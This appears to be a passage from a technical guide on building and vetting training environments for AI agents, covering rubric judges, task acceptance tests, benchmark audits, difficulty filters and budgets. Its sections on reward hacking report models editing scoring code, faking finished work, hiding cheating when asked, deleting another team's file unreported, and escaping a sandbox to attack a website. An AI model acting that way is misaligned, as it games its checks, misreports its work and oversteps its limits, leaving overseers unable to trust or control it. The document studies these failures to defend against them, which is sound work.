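*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assigning credit, and its results favour rewarding the whole attempt. GPT-5 turned recorded conversations into checklists of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight and a clear condition for passing, and a smaller model judged new attempts against them. Step-by-step credit produced the fastest early progress but then the earliest and worst collapse, while performance kept improving with credit for the whole attempt. *CM2* attributes this to noise in the judge and the simulated tools, which has more influence when each step is credited separately. Echoverse's run lasted only about 50 training steps, so it may have ended before a similar collapse. The results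 suggest using detailed criteria but adding up the points before assigning credit.

CM2 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score from 18.6% to 26.8% when it assigned credit to whole attempts. Imitation training on the same examples resulted in a score of 18.4%.

Rules about individual steps can also teach bad habits. Agent World Model gives −1 for a badly formed tool call and ends the attempt, which made attempts about 27% faster on average. But its rules also require a successful tool call in longer attempts, so an agent can't just decline a request. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training, and Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect the format reward caused the drop. Uber's grader penalises repeating a successful call with the same arguments. In the lamp shop, this rule would penalise an agent for calling `get_order`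 again to confirm the refund had gone through.

### Rubric rewards for documents, slides and analysis

Much office work produces something that can't be graded by checking a database. Suppose the bookkeeper from the month-end example has to write a memo to the board. A rubric could require the memo to give the correct cash balance of $84,310, explain the rise in travel costs, and leave out trivial discrepancies. Code can check the first requirement and a model can probably check the second, but the third depends on what the board considers trivial.

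Models can agree closely with experts on some written work. In *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors scored essays, and a model with a structured rubric agreed with them at 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.76 for a system called Text-LLM. This is encouraging for documents with established standards, but the study involved only two tutors, and essays are easier to judge than financial analyses. A judge also has to look at the layout of slides and the formulas in a spreadsheet. The Center for AI Safety's experience with architecture projects shows what can go wrong when a judge doesn't inspect the underlying file.

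Better rubrics seem to help. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap. This made judges more accurate, and models trained with the resulting rewards matched human preferences better on open-ended writing.

The choice of judge also has a large effect. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and dropping attempts on which they strongly disagreed did. However, the dropped attempts may be the ones that need the most judgement. Adding more judges also has limits. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading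 models made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

It can be hard to tell whether a rising rubric score means better work. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), judging 50 training steps cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell. The number of test responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A repeat of the comparison with a different judge showed a change in the same direction, but the paper describes the result as inconclusive.

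The main argument against training on such work is that a judge can become less accurate as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index was also far more lenient than people towards newer models. Judges can also reward style. When researchers rephrased the responses of a model trained with one kind of step-by-step judge, 43% of its reward gain disappeared.

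The argument for using a model as the judge is that tasks involving documents and analysis make up much of the work people want agents to do, and training would otherwise leave them out. Random errors in a judge may only slow learning, and Mehta and colleagues' results show that a model can improve on expert-written criteria. The argument is strongest when most criteria are facts a judge can look up, and weakest when they concern taste. A sensible compromise is to have code check the numbers and files first, use a model for narrow factual questions, and leave taste out of the reward until the judge's grades have matched experts' grades on the current model's own work.

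Expert comparison is too slow to supply the reward, but it can test whether the reward is working. A builder could show experts pairs of outputs, one from before training and one from after, in random order and without labels. GDPval's experts took more than an hour per comparison, and at that pace 30 pairs would take one person about a week. If the two versions were equally good, the trained model would win at least 21 of the 30 only about 2% of the time, so such a result is unlikely to be luck.

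## Testing tasks before training on them

The agent should refuse the version of Dana's request dated 10 April, and the grader checks that the `refunds` table is empty. The table starts empty, so an agent that never opens the order also scores 1. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this fault in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, and success means leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks and so scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

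This kind of fault is easy to miss when reading the grader, because the check is correct but incomplete. Running an agent that does nothing reveals the fault immediately.

### An acceptance procedure

These tests are ordered roughly from the least work to the most. A task that fails one should be repaired before anyone spends time on the next.

| Test | Required result | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
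| 1. Grade the untouched starting state | Fail | The goal is already met, or the grader accepts everything |
| 2. Run the reference solution and grade the result | Pass | The task is impossible, or the grader rejects correct work |
| 3. Run an agent that does nothing and sends an empty reply | Fail | The grader counts silence as an answer, or another part of the system completes the task |
| 4. Run an agent that acts and answers at random | Fail | The agent can guess the answer |
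| 5. Run a strong agent told to score without doing the work | Fail | The grader accepts a shortcut, or the answer is within reach |
| 6. Give the task to a person who hasn't seen the solution | Pass | The request is ambiguous, or necessary information is missing |

Szot and colleagues automate the first two tests. Their pipeline rejects any task that doesn't satisfy both conditions:

v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π\*, Db⁰)) = 1.

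Db⁰ is the starting database, v is the grader, and π\* is the reference solution, a program that calls the same functions as the agent. Exec(π\*, Db⁰) is the database after that program runs. In the lamp shop, the grader must return 0 when there are no refunds and 1 after `create_refund(order_id=1042, item_id=2, quantity=1)`.

Like CUA-Gym's similar check, the rule can accept a grader that is too lenient. A builder can make the test stricter by deliberately damaging the reference solution, for example by refunding the mugs as well, or the lamp on the older order, and every damaged version should fail. The rule can also be satisfied when the model that writes every part of the task makes the same mistake about the request in each part.

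The rule would also reject the April task, since the correct final database is the untouched one. The builder can keep the task by requiring the agent to record its refusal, for example by closing each request with a decision and a reason. The grader then checks for "refused" and "more than 30 days since delivery", so an agent that does nothing fails.

Unlike the first test, the test with the do-nothing agent runs the whole system, including any simulated customer and any model that judges the reply. Zhu and colleagues found that a model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

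Guessing is harder to notice because it can produce a pass rate that looks suitable for training. If Dana's order is the only one in the shop, the refund tool accepts three first refunds: one mug, two mugs or the lamp. An agent that picks one at random passes a third of the time. About 96% of groups of eight runs would then contain both successes and failures, so the task would seem ideal for training. But the model could learn to refund item 2 without learning to read the message. Adding orders and checking more fields makes guessing less likely to work. If 100 random runs produce no passes, the chance of guessing correctly is probably below 3%.

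A random agent should also try giving every possible answer at once. Some τ-bench tasks accept any reply that contains the right text, so an agent that copies out the entire database passes them.

### Sending an agent to look for loopholes

The result of the fifth test depends heavily on its instructions. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted loophole. They fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5% of the new loopholes under an ordinary prompt, but about 35% when the prompt asked it to look for them. Testing with only the ordinary prompt would therefore have missed most of the loopholes the model could find.

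Even when explicitly asked to find loopholes, agents missed about two-thirds of them, so a single run that finds none is weak evidence that the task has none. A builder should use the strongest model available, repeat the search, and give one copy of the agent the grader's source code. A person or another model should then read every passing attempt, because an agent told to cheat may pass by doing the task properly.

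This test also needs the strictest isolation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### The person who hasn't seen the solution

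In the sixth test, a person attempts the task with only Dana's message and the agent's own tools and documents. This can reveal ambiguity that a reference solution can't, such as two lamps that both qualify for a refund. If the person has a good reason for choosing a lamp the builder didn't intend, the builder should change the request or accept both answers. If the person made a mistake, a second person can try.

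At ten minutes each, testing 10,000 tasks this way would take one person about 42 working weeks. Testing a random sample of 60 instead would take ten hours, and if people solve all 60, probably fewer than 5% of all the tasks have this kind of fault. The remaining human time is best spent on tasks that the model never solves.

Pandya and colleagues use an agent for part of this testing. It operates the application's interface, reads the source code and queries the database, so it can tell a goal that the application can't support from one that is merely difficult. This works well for checking whether a task is possible, but not for checking whether the request is clear, because the agent can see things that the trained model will not.

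### What audits have found in published benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned these concerns into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main criteria. The first is that an agent can succeed at a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is that a passing score means the agent succeeded. In 2025 they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults under the first criterion, seven had faults under the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

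Some of the errors were large. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them, because the tests weren't properly isolated from the agent. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not their arrangement. OSWorld understated one agent's score on its Chrome tasks by 28 points because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks.

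The checklist also helped with CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still under development that tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In trial runs, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack because of a shortcut through the test network. A pass rate near 100% on a supposedly hard task is as suspicious as one near zero.

A later audit suggests that these problems were still widespread in 2026. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a coding agent that studies how a benchmark produces its scores, searches for flaws, and writes a program to exploit them. The program may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

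BenchJack reads the benchmark's code before it starts, so its results show that a shortcut exists but don't measure how often a model in training would find it. The shortcut is still worth repairing, since training may give a model thousands of chances to find it. When the team alternated attacks with repairs on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld within three rounds.

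### The main kinds of reward hacking

An agent can get a high score without doing the intended work and without breaking any written rule. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore defines cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This definition suits people who build training environments, because a shortcut earns the same reward whether or not the model took it deliberately.

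Some agents edit the tests or the scoring code, so the score no longer depends on their work. Others find a stored answer in places such as leftover files, a project's later history or a public website. NIST reports that when the data company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

Agents also claim to have done work they haven't done. The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test by the evaluation group METR in which o1-preview had to make a training script run faster. After several failures, o1-preview passed off a slightly altered copy of an existing model as the result of training. An office agent might similarly report that it had checked every invoice when it had opened only three.

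In a less obvious kind, the agent reaches the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it filed no report. A grader that measured only free space would have given it full marks.

Careful design reduces these problems but doesn't permanently solve them. To make its tasks robust to cheating, METR had tried them on people and agents, yet its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports newer models modifying the scoring code and gaining access to existing answers. The loophole test therefore needs repeating with each new generation of models.

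### How often current models cheat

The newest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
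| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, as 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom, however, is far too large to be noise. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers.

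Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity problems. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. A detailed warning against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating is harder to prevent this way during training, because a model that ignores the warning still receives the reward.

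Changing the environment seems more dependable. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tool-use tasks with built-in shortcuts. Simple hardening cut exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, without lowering task success. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a builder should test for loopholes on hard tasks too.

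Even a low rate of successful cheating can spoil a hard task. If a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats successfully in another 0.8%, cheating accounts for 44% of the rewarded attempts. These grading errors also share a cause.

Reading an agent's attempts is a better way to detect cheating than asking the agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks and found that a model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the cheating attempts included an explicit rationale. A judge has to look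 at the actions as well as the reasoning to catch the rest.

### Effects beyond the task

Loopholes in training tasks matter more if models go on to exploit other kinds, and EleutherAI's experiment suggests that some models do. After fine-tuning on worked examples of 13 kinds of loophole, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of new kinds in coding problems without being asked, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. Smaller Qwen models that were trained with reinforcement learning learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt encouraged it, so a single loophole in a training set won't necessarily corrupt a model.

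Faisal reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data. An exploitable task is therefore worse than a useless one, which only wastes computer time, because it can change how the model behaves even in environments that have no fault.

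That may be why the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as an environment's most important quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

### Choosing the difficulty

Once a task passes these tests, the builder measures how often the model to be trained can solve it. Three published rules of thumb look quite different:

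- Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.
- Amazon AGI Lab favours tasks that the model solves about 30–70% of the time.
- Pandya and colleagues try each task four times and keep those the model solves once, twice or three times.

The table shows how these rules affect a task with a known pass rate p. The chance of no success in 64 attempts is (1 − p)⁶⁴. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The four-attempt filter uses the same formula with exponents of 4 instead of 8.

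| True pass rate | No success in 64 attempts | Mixed group of 8 | Kept by the four-attempt filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | 34% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 57% | 34% |
| 30% | Almost never | 94% | 75% |
| 50% | Almost never | 99% | 88% |
| 70% | Almost never | 94% | 75% |
| 90% | Almost never | 57% | 34% |

At a 2% pass rate, only about one group in seven is useful, so the model makes around 54 attempts for each group it can learn from. Between 30% and 70%, almost every group is useful. The interviewees' figure is best read as the minimum pass rate for admitting a task, and Amazon's figure as the range in which to use most of the computer time. The two sources also agree about the upper end, since one interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

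A training set still needs some harder tasks. Interviewees described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves. Amazon's sampler adjusts to the model's progress by tracking recent results and changing how often it picks each task. Pandya and colleagues filtered once, before a run of about 50 steps. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee mixed groups later, because the filtering was based on the starting model's results. In a longer run, more tasks could become too easy as the model improves.

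Small samples also lead to many tasks being misclassified. A task with a true pass rate of 50% produces three, four or five successes in eight attempts only 71% of the time, so it appears to fall outside Amazon's range the other 29%. Combining results from several recent groups is better than dropping a task after one bad group.

Difficulty filters can also select tasks with faulty graders. Suppose a model can't solve any of 1,000 tasks. The four-attempt filter removes them all if the grader is sound, but if the grader wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, about 340 tasks survive and appear suitably difficult. The loophole test should therefore come before the difficulty filter, and somebody should read the successful attempts at any task with a low pass rate.

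### What a pass rate of zero means

If a model fails all 64 attempts, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, the rate at which 64 straight failures would happen 5% of the time. With 128 failures, the limit falls to about 2.3%. More attempts can narrow the range but can't show that success is impossible.

A pass rate of zero doesn't show why the model failed. The task might be too hard for this model, the application might lack a necessary button, the request might be unclear, or the grader might reject correct work. The limits on each attempt can also be too tight. Pandya and colleagues allowed 50 turns in training but 100 actions in evaluation, so a task that needs 60 actions could be solvable in evaluation but impossible in training. The builder should measure pass rates under the limits that training will use.

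The acceptance tests help distinguish these causes. If the reference solution passes within the limits, the software and the grader can handle at least one correct solution. If a person succeeds without seeing that solution, the request contains enough information. If both succeed, the most likely explanation is that the task is too hard for the current model. One founder similarly told Barber and Denain that a zero is worrying unless another annotator has attempted the task blind and succeeded.

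A stronger model's failure is weaker evidence about whether a task is possible. Szot and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 four attempts at each task and discarded the task if all four failed. That makes sense for collecting demonstrations, because there is no successful attempt to imitate. As a test of feasibility, it would discard hard tasks along with broken ones. Pandya and colleagues keep a task that the stronger model fails if their separate check finds it possible.

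The builder can hold back a sound task with a pass rate of zero while the model trains on easier tasks that use the same skills. The builder can then retest the task every few hundred training steps and add it to training when the model starts to succeed.

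## Dividing a budget between environments, tasks and quality

Testing tasks costs money, and so does creating tasks that fail the tests. A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many applications to build or buy, how many tasks to write for each, and how much to spend on getting each task right. Some laboratories face only part of this choice. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes buyers that already own their environments and ask outside firms mainly for tool calls, rubrics and grading functions.

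### What sellers charge

The interviews that Barber and Denain held in early 2026 are still the best public source on prices. Their interviewees put a close copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000 and most tasks at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a task cost $20,000. The usual figure for a simple website copy, about $20,000, comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science*, in which Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

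The newest prices come from China. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from November, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for a recording of one user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a recording of a complete piece of work. These prices are only loosely comparable with the American ones because a model can imitate a recording, whereas a reinforcement learning task also needs working software and a grader. *The data industry is still immature* gives second-hand reports of prices above $1 million for a single environment.

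Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, with no separate figure for environments. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for high-end training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $290 million. These two estimates of Chinese spending can't both be right unless they cover different things.

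A high price doesn't guarantee good data. The same Huxiu article describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the people doing the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding. Buyers now train a model with and without each seller's data, and permanently drop sellers whose data makes no difference. A team spending $1 million could run the same test on a small first order.

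### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

The best-known argument for expensive tasks comes from the founders of Mechanize. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from what it costs to train on one task. They expected an attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, and priced tokens at $15 per million, the rate customers then paid for the model Grok 4:

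500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training run.

Laboratories reuse tasks, and training on one task across five runs costs $2,400 in total. The argument is that data and compute are complements, so a laboratory that pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 training on it has saved money on the wrong input. The founders predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

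Mechanize sells carefully built environments and ends the article by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are debatable. The $15 is a retail price and probably well above what the computing costs a laboratory. With eight attempts per task instead of 64, the total falls from $2,400 to $300. Redwood Research guessed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that one run on a hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000. It is also unclear whether task prices have risen to the predicted level. The top of the usual range in early 2026 was $2,000, and nobody seems to have published an American price per task since.

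People who build automatic pipelines can point to evidence that more tasks help. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of CUA-Gym's generated tasks, with the same starting model and settings. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score and showed no sign of levelling off, while the two smaller runs levelled off nearer the starting point. Leading developers use such tasks too. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

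A bad task wastes $2,400 only if it gets through screening and reaches the full run. At Mechanize's prices one attempt costs $7.50, so screening a task with eight trial attempts costs $60. Automatic pipelines discard a lot of candidates. One that Kourabi and Patel describe started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, under 5%. However, Mechanize also complains about dull and repetitive tasks, which are harder to screen out than broken ones. Wang and colleagues compared generated tasks only with more generated tasks. Nobody has published a comparison of hand-built and generated tasks bought for the same money, which would settle the matter.

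### SynthAPI: 849 models trained on different mixtures

Szot and colleagues asked a narrower question: if the number of tasks is fixed, what should they consist of? Their pipeline, SynthAPI, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 applications, with a median of 144 functions each, and 458,752 tasks. The team then varied four things:

- A, the number of applications, from 8 to 64;
- T, the number of different instructions per application, from 8 to 1,024;
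- S, the number of starting databases for each instruction;
- D, the amount of data in each database, where 1 is the minimum the task needs and higher values add distractors.

The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. Raising D makes the databases fuller without adding tasks.

For every mixture, the team trained Qwen3.5 models to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. This produced 849 trained models in four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The team scored them on AppWorld and four newly generated applications. A score of 0 means no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 means the best result achieved by any trained model.

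The best mixture depended on the budget. For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight applications gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 applications were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The best number of databases per instruction also grew with the number of tasks: one up to about 512 tasks, two up to about 4,096, and four beyond that. With eight applications, even 1,024 tasks used only about half of a typical application's functions, which left the rest available for new tasks.

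The team fitted one formula to these results:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling, and it rises whenever A, S or D doubles. The second is the share of the ceiling that the model reaches, which depends on the number of instructions per application. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted values are c₀ = −0.25, c₁ = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With one database per instruction and D = 2, they give:

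| Total tasks | 8 applications | 64 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With 512 tasks, 64 applications get only eight tasks each, so the model reaches 65% of a high ceiling. With 4,096 tasks it reaches about 90%, and the higher ceiling starts to improve results. With eight applications, the model gains little from the extra tasks because it is already close to its ceiling.

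To test the formula, Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of the training runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the scores of the other quarter. The average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

### Two recipes with 32,768 tasks each

The team also compared two recipes directly. The last three rows apply the formula to the 9-billion-parameter model.

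| | More instructions | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Applications (A) | 32 | 64 |
| Instructions per application (T) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Databases per instruction (S) | 1 | 4 |
| Amount of data (D) | 2 | 4 |
| Total tasks | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Ceiling | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Share of ceiling reached | 98% | 93% |
| Predicted score | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The varied recipe won on all four benchmarks at all three model sizes tested. These are its leads in percentage points:

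| Benchmark | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (challenge set) | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| New generated applications | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| BFCLv3, multi-turn tasks | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ASTRA-Bench (personal assistant tasks) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The last two rows are the fairer test, because the team used the first two benchmarks to develop the recipe. The leads are consistent but small compared with the effect of training itself. On AppWorld, the recipe with more instructions raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 26.4% to 53.0%, and variety added another 3.2 points. On ASTRA-Bench, the largest model did slightly worse after training with either recipe.

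The comparison also changes A, S and D together, so it can't show how much the extra applications contributed. The formula can't show this either, because it multiplies the three and so assumes that doubling any of them is equally useful. Its designers chose that form, and other forms might fit the data about as well. The formula still suggests that a builder should first try new databases and distractors for existing tasks, which need only more generated records, since going from 32 to 64 simple websites costs $640,000 at market prices.

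These results all come from supervised training on successful attempts. Szot and colleagues say that running reinforcement learning for every mixture would have cost too much. The difference affects how to divide a budget because imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, can use tasks that the model always solves. The experiment also used only tasks that GLM-5.2 had solved, so it reveals little about how much broken tasks harm training. Variety may well overtake quantity in reinforcement learning too, but probably not at the same crossover points of 512 and 4,096 tasks. A smaller check on data from SimSAT, the pipeline with simulated tools, found a similar crossover at around 1,000 tasks, also with supervised training.

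### More environments or more attempts

CUA-Gym compares models trained, again with supervised learning, on different numbers of environments. With about 3,000 successful attempts in total, a model trained on 80 environments (38 attempts in each) had what Wang and colleagues call a "modest" advantage over one trained on 10 (300 in each). Increasing the attempts to 75 in each of the same 80 environments helped substantially more. The resulting model also beat the 10-environment model, but it saw 6,000 attempts, twice as many, so that result alone is not strong evidence for variety.

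Pandya and colleagues found the opposite for extra attempts. They trained on Echoverse's twelve environments and increased the number of successful demonstrations from about 6,400 to 20,000. Scores inside the simulated applications kept rising, but on live websites they stalled:

| Benchmark | 6,400 attempts | 20,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 54.8% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 40.1% | 37.2% |

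Adding environments, by contrast, continued to help on WebVoyager, which reached its best score with the full set.

The two findings are consistent when counted per environment. CUA-Gym's extra attempts raised the number per environment from 38 to 75, while Echoverse's raised it from about 530 to 1,670. SynthAPI's formula is consistent with them too, putting its 9-billion-parameter model at 93% of the ceiling with 128 instructions per application and 96% with 256. The benchmarks and applications differ too much for an exact rule, but a builder with fewer than 100 tasks in an application should probably add tasks, and one with more than 500 should probably add an application.

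### One million dollars, spent two ways

Suppose a team has $1 million for environments, tasks and the compute to train on them. It could choose a broad plan and buy 20 simple website copies with cheap tasks, or choose a close plan and buy one faithful copy of a complex product with expensive tasks. Under both plans, the team spends $2,400 on compute per task, which is Mechanize's figure.

| | Broad plan | Close plan |
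|---|---|---|
| Environments | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Left for tasks and compute | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost of each task with compute | $200 + $2,400 | $2,000 + $2,400 |
| Number of tasks | 230 | 159 |

An expensive task costs ten times as much to buy, but the broad plan gets only 45% more tasks because compute dominates both totals. Some tasks will also be broken. If 90% of the expensive ones work, the close plan has 143 good tasks. The share of cheap tasks that must work for the broad plan to match it depends on the other assumptions:

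| Assumption | Cheap tasks that must work |
|---|---|
| $2,400 of compute on every task | 62% |
| $300 of compute on every task | 23% |
| $60 of screening on every task, then $2,400 on those that work | 16% |

The audits of generated environments described earlier found that between about half and nearly nine in ten tasks were workable, so without screening the first row could favour either plan. Perfect screening would make the broad plan the better choice. Real screening is less reliable, because eight failures can mean either that a task is hard or that it is broken. Spreading the cost of the environments over three successive models lowers the first figure only slightly, from 62% to 55%.

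These figures count every working task as equally useful, which Mechanize disputes. At $2,400 of compute, the broad plan allows training on at most 230 tasks, even if all of them work, so it is the worse choice if a model learns more than about 1.6 times as much from an expensive task as from a cheap one. At $300 of compute, the broad plan has 1,200 tasks, and it is worse only if the model learns more than four times as much from an expensive task. This ratio matters more than any of the prices, but nobody has measured it.

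The model's purpose can matter more than these calculations. A company whose staff work all day in one product has little use for 20 websites. A general agent clearly needs more than one application, but 20 may be too many for this budget, since each would get only 11 or 12 tasks. Building eight would leave money for 323 tasks, about 40 per application, which is closer to what worked best in SynthAPI at that size.

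### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Redwood Research doubted a prediction, made by some people in 2025, that better environments would produce a sudden gain in capability. Those people reasoned that laboratories had increased the compute for reinforcement learning but used it on poor tasks, so good tasks would bring rapid progress. Redwood countered that laboratories had been buying better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included those improvements. Steady progress consists of many advances that each look enormous to the people working on them, and the trend would slow without the next one. Better environments would cause a jump only if building them were a much better use of effort than the work laboratories gave up to do it.

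Kourabi and Patel's account of OpenAI supports the first step. They report that its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. Those gains were already part of the trend before anybody predicted a jump. The controlled experiments are also more consistent with gradual improvement than with a jump, since SynthAPI's better recipe added between 0.3 and 7 points.

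Redwood Research probably underestimated how quickly automation would progress when it guessed that models might need about three more years before they could build high-quality environments mostly on their own. By 2026, models were writing the applications, records and graders for Agent World Model, CUA-Gym and Echoverse. Much of that output was faulty, so the guess may still hold for high-quality environments.

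Progress on paid work has also sped up. The best score on the Remote Labor Index roughly quadrupled between February and July 2026, which looks more like a jump than a steady trend. But scores this close to zero can multiply quickly, and a better set-up probably accounts for part of the rise. How much of the rise came from environments is unknown. A laboratory could find out by training the same starting model twice with equal compute, once on its 2025 environments and once on its 2026 ones, but none appears to have published such a test.

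## Repairing and replacing environments: what breaks and how often

A budget for environments also has to cover repairs, because tasks that pass every test before release can still be broken in ways that appear only once many agents attempt them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives a rare account of how much work repairs can take. The lab spent over 400 hours checking the desktop benchmark OSWorld before releasing it in April 2024. By July 2025, about ten people had spent two months fixing some 300 problems reported by outside users. If they worked full time, the repairs took around 420 person-days, which is 1.4 per problem and about eight times the effort of the original checks.

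### Three causes that run at different speeds

Environments need revising because use exposes defects, because the software they copy changes, and because models outgrow the tasks.

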